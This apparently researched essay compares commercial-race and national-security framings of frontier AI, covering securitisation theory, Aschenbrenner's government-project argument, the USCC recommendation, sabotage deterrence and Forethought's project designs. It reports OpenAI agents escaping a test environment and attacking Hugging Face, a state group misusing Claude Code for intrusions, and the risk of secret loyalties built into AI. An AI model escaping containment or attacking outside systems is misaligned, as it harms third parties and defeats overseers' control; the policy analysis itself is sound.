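# Frontier AI as a Commercial Race or a National-Security Project: How Governments, Labs and Investors Frame It

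## The two descriptions, and how to tell which one is being acted on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called frontier labs, train these models, largely with private money. Most of these labs are in the United States. Governments, companies and investors describe frontier AI in two ways. Under the commercial-race framing, it is a product market in which firms, and the countries that host them, compete for customers, capital and market share. Under the national-security framing, it is a capability that affects a state's survival or military power, so the state may direct its development, restrict it or keep it secret.

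In 2026 both descriptions applied to one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to a Reuters report carried by Mint, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus (the S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public) that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue and that the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk to national security. The Pentagon was still among the listed risks when Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Evidently, a company may have to warn shareholders about the government even when it sells the government very little.

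### The actors, and what their systems can do

OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Researchers who thought OpenAI was moving too fast left to found Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it now sells its own models, called Gemini. Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's company, makes the Llama models. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Nvidia designs the chips that much of this AI runs on. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm, invests in AI companies and has paid for campaigns against AI regulation. Palantir and Scale AI sell AI to armed forces.

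In the United States, the White House sets AI policy, the Pentagon buys AI systems, and the Commerce Department controls exports. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. China's best-known developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Alibaba. Its main economic planning body is the National Development and Reform Commission. The European Union matters mainly as a regulator, through its AI Act, and Britain has a government institute that tests models.

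An incident described in Anthropic's October filing explains why states care about capability now. The company says that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. A limited number of the intrusions succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The other worry is copying. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) relays Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, put more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Both sets of numbers are specific, but they come from an interested party, since Anthropic has long argued for tighter controls on China. Anthropic's revenue has also grown, reaching $16.8 billion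 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, against $16.3 billion for the whole first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

### "Race with China"

Both framings use the phrase "AI race". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Zuckerberg made a claim about market position when he told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Altman had made a claim about national security in 2017, when he warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of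 dollars of public money to match it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at or above human level across most cognitive work.) One official later concluded that Altman's story was a sales pitch.

The phrase also doesn't settle what a government should do, since people have cited the race as a reason both to withhold chips from China and to sell them. Amodei wants tight export controls on chips because he thinks China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily" if it gets powerful AI first. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI czar, took winning to mean that the world runs on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Nvidia, which would sell those chips, takes a similar view.

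As early as 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. It warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict could become more likely. It also found some basis for the rhetoric, since research groups were competing for a limited pool of talent and China had announced ambitious goals. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that no AI arms race existed, but warned that competitors who believe in one may skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage thought that the corner-cutting was already happening.

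Whether "race" is the right word depends on what it describes. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, since AI is a general-purpose technology, but that competition in its military applications could well become one. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet distinguishes between many people building AI fast and a situation in which going fast is the best selfish move. Only the second could justify imposing heavy burdens on others or giving up on coordination. A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as, in practice, a race between mostly American companies.

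The underlying disagreement is about whether a lead would last. Arbel and Tokson think it would not, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson allow for one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and the leader's advantage compounds, but they expect hardware and electricity to limit it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take that exception much more seriously, granting that an "intelligence explosion" could hand one state a decisive advantage. They still oppose racing, because the United States might lose, the contest could set off a war, and humans might lose control of the result. Fast recursive self-improvement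 would defeat the argument that knowledge leaks, but not these three. Companies have a commercial reason to pursue it too. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If so, Anthropic is trying to keep its customers by pursuing the same mechanism that could give a state a lasting lead.

Much of the critical writing accuses industry of invoking China to advance its own interests. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that since the mid-2010s, industry-motivated actors have used the arms-race idea mainly to resist regulation. He and Heeks's review of the literature on an "AI cold war" traces the framing largely to officials and policy pundits who see dual-use AI as key to security. It also reports critics' charge that the framing promotes the commercial interests of technology firms and defence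 contractors. There are fewer separate critics than the number of sources suggests, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 warning and the research behind the Transformer article. On the other side, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US defence think tank, argues that Beijing uses every tool of state power to favour its own companies in technological competition. If so, there is a rivalry between states, even if American lobbyists gain from describing it.

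### How a subject becomes a security matter

The best-known theory of this process is securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that, in their account, no issue is a security issue by nature. Someone with authority, usually in government or another part of the elite, declares that something valued (the "referent object", often the state) faces a threat to its existence. This claim is only a "securitising move" until the relevant audience accepts it. Once accepted, it legitimises measures outside the normal rules. In the usual example, traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks, yet only terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. Gad and Petersen (2012) argue that security policy is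 distinctive because it ties political problems to survival, shortage of time and extraordinary means.

A useful question from the theory is "Security for whom?", as E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* puts it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay widely read in Washington that the survival of "the free world" was at stake. Anthropic's prospectus warns of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Both texts describe threats to survival, but only the essay is a securitising move, because Aschenbrenner was asking for a national mobilisation, whereas a prospectus tells potential investors about risks.

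It is harder to say whether any such move has succeeded. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts three American policies as successful securitisation: export controls on semiconductors, limits on Chinese investment in AI and visa restrictions on Chinese researchers. That may be too generous, because export controls and visa rules rest on standing law. By the strict standard of 1998, they look more like ordinary policy justified on security grounds.

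### Why the framing matters, and why words prove little

The framing matters because it determines which procedure governments follow. They normally weigh a product's benefits against its harms, in public and at some length. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how security language turns these decisions into yes-or-no questions of national survival, and shows the large AI companies adopting that language in their 2025 submissions to the White House. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match human ones. A race can also begin because people believe they are already in one. Each side sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response, a pattern that international relations scholars call the security dilemma.

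Still, the words are poor evidence of what anyone is doing. In American AI policy, security language has often supported lighter rules for companies, not the expansion of state powers that securitisation theory would lead one to expect. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and cites beating China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data, which is a commercial request. Investors have their own reasons to blur the line between commercial and security work. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, identifies a boom in defence and dual-use technology and a rise of "patriotic tech" that weakens the boundary between civil and military work.

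A related problem is that governments apply the same words to different things in official texts, which Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They collected policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025 and computed which words appear within 15 words of each other more often than chance, with higher scores meaning closer association. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American texts (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.242). In the EU texts, safety applies to products that need a certificate; in the American texts, to systems whose failure rate engineers can lower; and in the Chinese texts, to content that might disturb public order. Some of the difference arises because the Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety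 and security. The American texts also include President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on returning to office, so they are a weak guide to the administration of 2026.

### Five tests

What governments, labs and investors do is a better guide than what they say to which description they are acting on, and five questions about their actions distinguish the two. Ownership here depends mainly on the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

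| Test | Answer in a commercial race | Answer in a national-security project |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Customers, shareholders and lenders | Taxpayers, through a public budget |
| Who owns the system? | The company | The state, or a company that holds it on the state's terms |
| Who decides on release? | The company's management | Officials with the power to forbid or order it |
| Who may know the details? | Anyone the company chooses to tell | People with a security clearance |
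| Who answers for harm? | The company, to courts, customers and shareholders | The government, to the legislature and the voters |

The easiest sign to check is who pays. Transformer reports that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget, while thezvi counts $141 billion that Anthropic alone has raised from investors. The comparison is rough because it covers one year of requests and several years of fundraising, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. However, funding is weak evidence of who has control.

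On the question of who decides to release a model, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares company heads to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because individuals such as Altman and Amodei make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Anthropic tells investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. But the government can limit this power even when it neither funded nor owns the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two such Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department relented.

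Secrecy tends to be an early sign that a government has begun to treat AI as a national-security project, because it can impose secrecy without buying anything. Security agencies can classify information and decide who takes part in a programme, powers that no company has. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China's government has told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States.

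Liability may be the best test of which description is being acted on, though it gets the least attention in speeches. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test its product before release. A government that decides whether the product is released but leaves the company liable for the consequences is using national-security powers at the company's expense.

### Customer, supervisor, owner

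The answers tend to fall into three groups, because a state can involve itself at three levels. As a customer, it buys AI much as a police force buys patrol cars. The police can negotiate or buy elsewhere, but the carmaker decides what to build. As a supervisor, the state controls how private firms build and release their systems. The United States regulates medicines this way. A drug company pays for the research and keeps the profits, but it may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. As an owner, the state directs the work or holds the asset itself, as the federal government does with the US Postal Service.

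When a government buys AI, it changes only the answer to who pays, and only in part. Supervision shifts the decision on release to officials and usually gives them access to details that the public never sees, while payment and ownership stay private. Government ownership can change all five answers, so calling a program a "Manhattan Project" implies much more than a large contract.

A single government measure can affect a company in more than one way. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that it could lose government business if its relations with US agencies worsened, a risk any supplier fears. Anthropic warned that commercial customers and partners might also leave because of what the government thinks of the company. A supply-chain risk designation is formally a buyer's decision, since it restricts what agencies and their contractors may use. But it affects a company that earns almost nothing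 from agencies mainly by influencing everyone else, which makes it more like a supervisor's sanction.

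## The proposals for a government-led AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, makes the best-known argument that Washington will do more than buy AI and supervise the firms that make it. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time he published the 165-page essay in June (Axios, 2024), so he may have stood to gain from some of the spending he predicted.

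In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this as something that will happen whether or not anyone likes it, but most of the chapter argues that nothing else would work.

### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the claim that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a bright high-school student, and he expected progress to continue at a similar rate. He thought that by 2025 or 2026, AI would bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, he expected companies to train models on chip clusters costing more than $100 billion, and AI agents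 to start automating software engineering widely. He thought AI systems would then take over AI research, and superintelligence (AI far above human ability) would follow by 2030.

He also claims that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a military conflict, and he thinks the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. In another chapter, he says that China is still in contention, according to the summary on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) site.

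He does not trust private companies with something this powerful, mainly because of security. If stealing model weights became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, he doubts that any company could prevent it without help from American intelligence agencies, which would bring extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work in secure rooms. He considers security almost enough reason on its own for a government project. He also argues that superintelligence would be a military weapon, and that democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces. A chief executive who controlled superintelligence, he warns, might even be able to overthrow the US government.

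He argues that competition could push labs to rush through the most dangerous period, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year when the situation might change every week. He says he isn't confident a government project would cope either.

The last premise of his argument is that the government will notice in time, as he thinks it did with Covid. In late February and early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected the mood in Washington about AI to change around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration such as AI hacking critical systems on its own. He expected the project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028.

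In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines the project as a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, which would not require literal nationalisation. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join under an arrangement modelled on the 1943 Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

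### What had come true by December 2026

Aschenbrenner's economic forecasts have held up better than his political ones. Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so his figure of $100 billion a year for the industry looks like roughly the right scale. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the yearly investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with private partners, at about $100 billion. As a share of GDP, that is close to the Manhattan Project's peak spending. The magazine sees Stargate as a step towards Aschenbrenner's government-led project, but committed investment doesn't guarantee that the data centres will be built, and private investors can build them without a government project.

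The frightening demonstration also came at roughly the predicted time. Gibbons recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. The evidence on espionage is less clear. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, a claim that outsiders cannot easily check. The Chinese labs that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude copied it through customer accounts, so a secure site would not have stopped them unless Anthropic had also stopped selling Claude.

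Washington has not reacted to AI as it did to Covid in March 2020. A *Foreign Affairs* article on the problems of the nuclear analogy, which Minval Politika reposted in Russian, says that reports of models escaping their test environments alarmed officials. It adds that such incidents are unlikely to sustain political pressure, because they have caused no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. The Covid analogy may fail for the same reason, since people could see hospitals filling up during the pandemic.

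The government has intervened, most clearly with its export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026. But by December the leading labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions for a joint effort, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it has not failed. But his claim that a government project is the only plausible response looks weaker, since officials have so far responded much less drastically.

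### The commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay, the idea appeared in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on what economic relations with China mean for American security. The report is dated 19 November, according to the letter in USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). MeriTalk counts 32 recommendations, six of them on emerging technology.

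The first proposal asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders.

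Dean Ball, a policy analyst, explained in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the rating would put the government first in line for every Nvidia chip, capacity in existing data centres, the models themselves, and equipment such as industrial electrical transformers. Ball considered this close to command-and-control power over whatever resources the race required. The government could not seize private assets, however, and the companies would still own what they built. Despite its name, the commission's programme would mostly make the government a very large customer with priority over all others.

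Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project had to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He compared the project to the space race and the Apollo programme.

The report offers very little evidence for its leading recommendation. Its chapter on the subject, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), claims that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's view that the United States and China are "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. Neither claim shows that AGI rewards the first mover, or that a state programme would reach it sooner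 than the companies. As far as Ball could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere else in nearly 800 pages. He suspected that some commissioners had inserted the passage as a trial balloon. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, defended it with the general argument that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power.

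Ball then listed questions that he thought the report should have addressed. He asked whether AGI is a weapon or is more like electricity and computers, on which every modern military depends but for which nobody would have wanted a Manhattan Project. He said that many of the military uses in the report, such as autonomous drones, might not need large general-purpose models. He also asked who would choose between the labs' technical approaches, whether the many foreign researchers at these companies could take part, and whether the military would ever release the result to the public. He doubted that the United States would win a race between command economies, and quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and fill it with chips as soon as its government decided to.

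In 2024 Ball expected the next generation of large models to disappoint and wondered whether anyone would need a $100 billion data centre. Investors' spending since then has undercut that doubt. But neither Kuiken nor Helberg answered his complaint about the missing evidence, which doesn't depend on that forecast.

### How the Manhattan Project worked, and what the analogy leaves out

The bomb project began slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium research could lead to extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt's government set up an advisory committee. On Aschenbrenner's account, Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research (about $135,000 today), and waited months for it. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months.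 The full-scale effort started in December 1941. The US Army later took charge, and firms such as DuPont built and operated plants under contract. The project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. Aschenbrenner treats this secrecy as a warning and suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials of his own proposed project.

An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that secrecy also suppressed dissent among the scientists, and that the German threat used to justify the Manhattan Project had largely faded by the time the work gathered pace. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition to restrict the bomb's use, but it did not stop the bombing of Hiroshima in August. A crash programme against one rival can outlast the reason for starting it, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to point this out.

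The largest difference between the US nuclear programme and AI is who started the work. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government initiated and oversaw the nuclear enterprise, understood the science and controlled the technology afterwards. In AI the companies came first, so a government AGI project would have to absorb or direct an existing industry, with its shareholders, foreign staff and customers, rather than create one as the state had to in 1941. The *Foreign Affairs* article notes that inspectors can track uranium much more easily than the ingredients of AI, and that AI spreads into almost every part of the economy while nuclear technology has relatively few uses.

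Gibbons sees the problem as one of "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Governments guard their warheads with soldiers and build systems to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. She writes that models deserve the same surety if they are as dangerous as some experts claim, but she questions whether it is achievable. The Hugging Face incident suggests that a company may not have positive control of a model even during a test.

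Gibbons and Aschenbrenner both think that company heads should not make decisions this important alone. An American president can face impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment or a military that refuses an illegal order, while AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. From this Gibbons concludes that the government should regulate every company, which would preserve a commercial market. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government should take charge of the work. His argument also depends on the claim that regulators would be too slow, which nobody can test before the emergency he describes.

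The comparison with the atomic bomb project works better for the people involved. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) searches Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for scientists' reasons for building something they thought might wipe out humanity, and finds them eerily similar to what AI developers now say. It concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will very probably build it. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it applies equally to companies and government laboratories.

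### Would rivals sabotage it?

Another objection is about how Beijing would react. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that superintelligence is a matter of national security but oppose a Manhattan Project for it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI.

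They argue that China's survival would be at risk if the United States built superintelligence, whether the United States lost control of it or kept control and could dictate terms to China. China therefore has a reason to stop the project before it finishes, and an American government would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

A rival state would also have the means to sabotage the project. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt the training data or degrade the training run, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying the data centre would multiply construction time by three to five and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders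 and hackers could still get in. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already exists. It recommends that governments keep the standoff stable by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, building large data centres far from cities and accepting inspections.

The objection applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, easy to see by satellite, whose top researchers would include many Chinese nationals. The commission never asked for such a compound. Funding and priority orders for firms that use their existing data centres would look much like ordinary industry activity in satellite images. Beijing would be alarmed instead by the commission's declared aim of racing to AGI, which a government could choose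 not to declare. Private ownership offers no protection either. Hendrycks and colleagues say that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", so their argument applies to any lab that seems close to superintelligence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that such a standoff would last. Each side must be able to see and attack the other's projects, so security has to keep out terrorists and criminals but not a rival state. That is plausible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but it may not always need so many. The standoff also conflicts directly with Aschenbrenner's plan, because the better a government secures its project, the less its rivals can know about it and the more reason they have to strike early.

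Covert sabotage is also difficult to use as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives an attacker cover. But a government that blames a failed run on bad luck will just try again. The threat can deter only if the victim recognises the attack, which raises the risk of retaliation. Aschenbrenner also expects sabotage attempts and wants the government to defend the data centres. His proposal to share the benefits with rivals might give them a reason to hold back, but only if they trusted a promise from a country that was about to become much stronger than they were.

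### One project or several

In his argument about the chain of command, Aschenbrenner assumes that power is safer with the government than with a company. He says governments have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, and that these checks have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He adds that the United States doesn't check the government's power over nuclear weapons by letting private companies keep their own arsenals.

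Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues against merging Western AGI projects into one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It expects AGI developers to work closely with the US government whether there is one or several. It argues that merging them would remove competitors with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. Merging would also reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI, because a monopolist has less need to sell its best systems. The project would be tied more closely to the president, who can give more attention to one project than to each of five. In the worst case, a small group could build secret loyalties into the AI systems and use them to seize permanent control, and few outsiders would be able to detect it.

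The disagreement depends on whether the old checks on government would still work. Several of them rely on people refusing to cooperate. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that a chief executive could stage a coup without the help of employees, because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president whose soldiers and officials were mostly AI systems could do the same, since systems trained to obey would be less likely to refuse an illegal order. Aschenbrenner's premise about automation therefore weakens his case for trusting the state. It doesn't make the case for trusting companies any stronger, because their internal checks were weaker to begin with.

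Forethought finds that a government-led project could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling all Western computing power could lengthen it, which would let the United States slow down when the danger was greatest. But China might centralise in response, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, and a single bureaucracy might innovate less. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would also find it hard to explain a pause.

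It is similarly uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would give an enemy a stronger motive to attack, and perhaps to attack earlier. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which argues for a larger government role, also says that a national project would be hard to secure. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies or require them to meet a high standard. Even if Aschenbrenner's strongest premise is right and no company can stop Chinese intelligence alone, it follows only that companies need the government's help.

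Forethought's best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, although it called this view very uncertain. It also rejected the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but a second firm can still make money if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Governments can get involved through defence contracts and partnerships without merging the labs. A regulator could also limit the leader's advantage, for example by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one. So far, events in 2026 fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's.

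### Four designs

"Government-led" could mean at least four arrangements. The table applies the five tests from the previous section to each. Some answers are inferences, because advocates of these arrangements have left some details unspecified.

| Test | State laboratory | Government-directed consortium | Soft nationalisation | Multinational body (Intelsat model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers and the member firms | Customers and investors, plus government contracts | Member states and other buyers of shares |
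| Who owns the system? | The state | Unsettled between the state and the firms | The firms | The shareholders; founding states each hold part of the encrypted weights |
| Who decides on release? | The president and senior officials | Officials, through a chain of command | Company managers, within limits that officials set | Two-thirds of votes plus two-thirds of the founding states |
| Who may know the details? | People with a security clearance | Vetted researchers and officials | Company staff, with clearances for a growing number of posts | Project staff and member governments |
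| Who answers for harm? | The government | Unsettled | The firms | Unsettled between the project and its members |

The state laboratory is closest to the popular image of the Manhattan Project. It has the clearest line of responsibility, and with no customers to lose, it could wait until a safety problem was solved. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. Even without commercial pressure, the laboratory could still face military pressure. It would also have to recruit researchers who now earn far more than civil servants, and Ball's question about foreign staff applies most strongly to it.

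Aschenbrenner proposes a consortium and compares its relationship with the Pentagon to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The comparison makes the proposal sound less radical than it is. Boeing sells stealth aircraft only to the government, but it has competitors, develops its own airliners and does not have to move its engineers to a secret site. Aschenbrenner would have the labs merge and postpone most private civilian uses until the world had stabilised. He leaves open who would own the weights after that, which could be the most important question about the arrangement.

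Under soft nationalisation, the firms remain private, but the state gradually gains control through contracts, priority orders, export rules and security clearances, until managers need official approval for most important decisions. The commission's recommendation would have been a step in this direction, and the restrictions of June 2026 were one. The advantage of soft nationalisation is that several firms survive, which partly addresses Forethought's worry about power. But the firms are less independent if they all depend on the goodwill of the same officials. Because no single law establishes the arrangement, legislators may also never vote on it as a whole.

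Proposals for a multinational body draw on two models. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, does research that its member states pay for. Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, sold a service and gave its members a return on their investment. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a CERN for AI as a variant that has drawn less interest from policymakers, and liken it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

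Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) prefers Intelsat as a model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI, and its members would ban frontier training outside it.

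Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States, with 52%, could carry ordinary decisions alone. Releasing a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any release, but it would need the agreement of five other founders to approve one. The requirement for founders' agreement probably matters more than the vote threshold, because the United States could come to meet the threshold alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote, and if they bought all of the 23% available to them and the votes were recalculated among states, the American share would rise to about 68%.

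The physical safeguards are meant to guard against a partner breaking the rules. Because half of the data centres would be on American soil, the leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would be needed to decrypt them. Of the four designs, this is the only one in which a foreign government could stop the work without attacking it.

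This proposal would deliberately create a monopoly, which may seem to contradict Forethought's earlier opposition to centralising. The note argues that a coalition of democracies would restrain any one country better than an American project would, because each member would fear the others. It still lists concentration of power among its main reservations when comparing the project with well-regulated private development. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that the arrangement should be explicitly temporary. It is unclear whether members could end it once it had produced superintelligence.

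The obvious difficulty is persuading the US government to join. In its note, Forethought suggests that partners could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chip-making machines. It concedes that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but thinks they would become more credible if governments came to expect an intelligence explosion. But Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of the technology in that situation, and American leaders might then be least willing to share it.

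## America's AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, 2025

Neither Aschenbrenner's consortium nor the commission's crash programme became policy in 2025. President Trump ordered an "AI Action Plan" at the start of his second term, and in February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what it should contain. The office received more than 10,000 comments (White House, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent theirs between 6 and 13 March. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a free reasoning model that OpenAI admitted was on a par with several American ones.

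### What the labs asked for

The three companies describe China differently. Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's submission as its vice president for global affairs, writes of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and of an American lead that is narrow and shrinking. He lists four Chinese advantages. The first two are that an authoritarian state can gather data, energy, talent and money quickly, and that China can use its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to push other countries towards Chinese AI. The other two come from the law in democracies, and both are legal problems for OpenAI itself. He argues that American state AI laws, and copyright law that doesn't clearly protect AI training, burden domestic companies more than Chinese ones.

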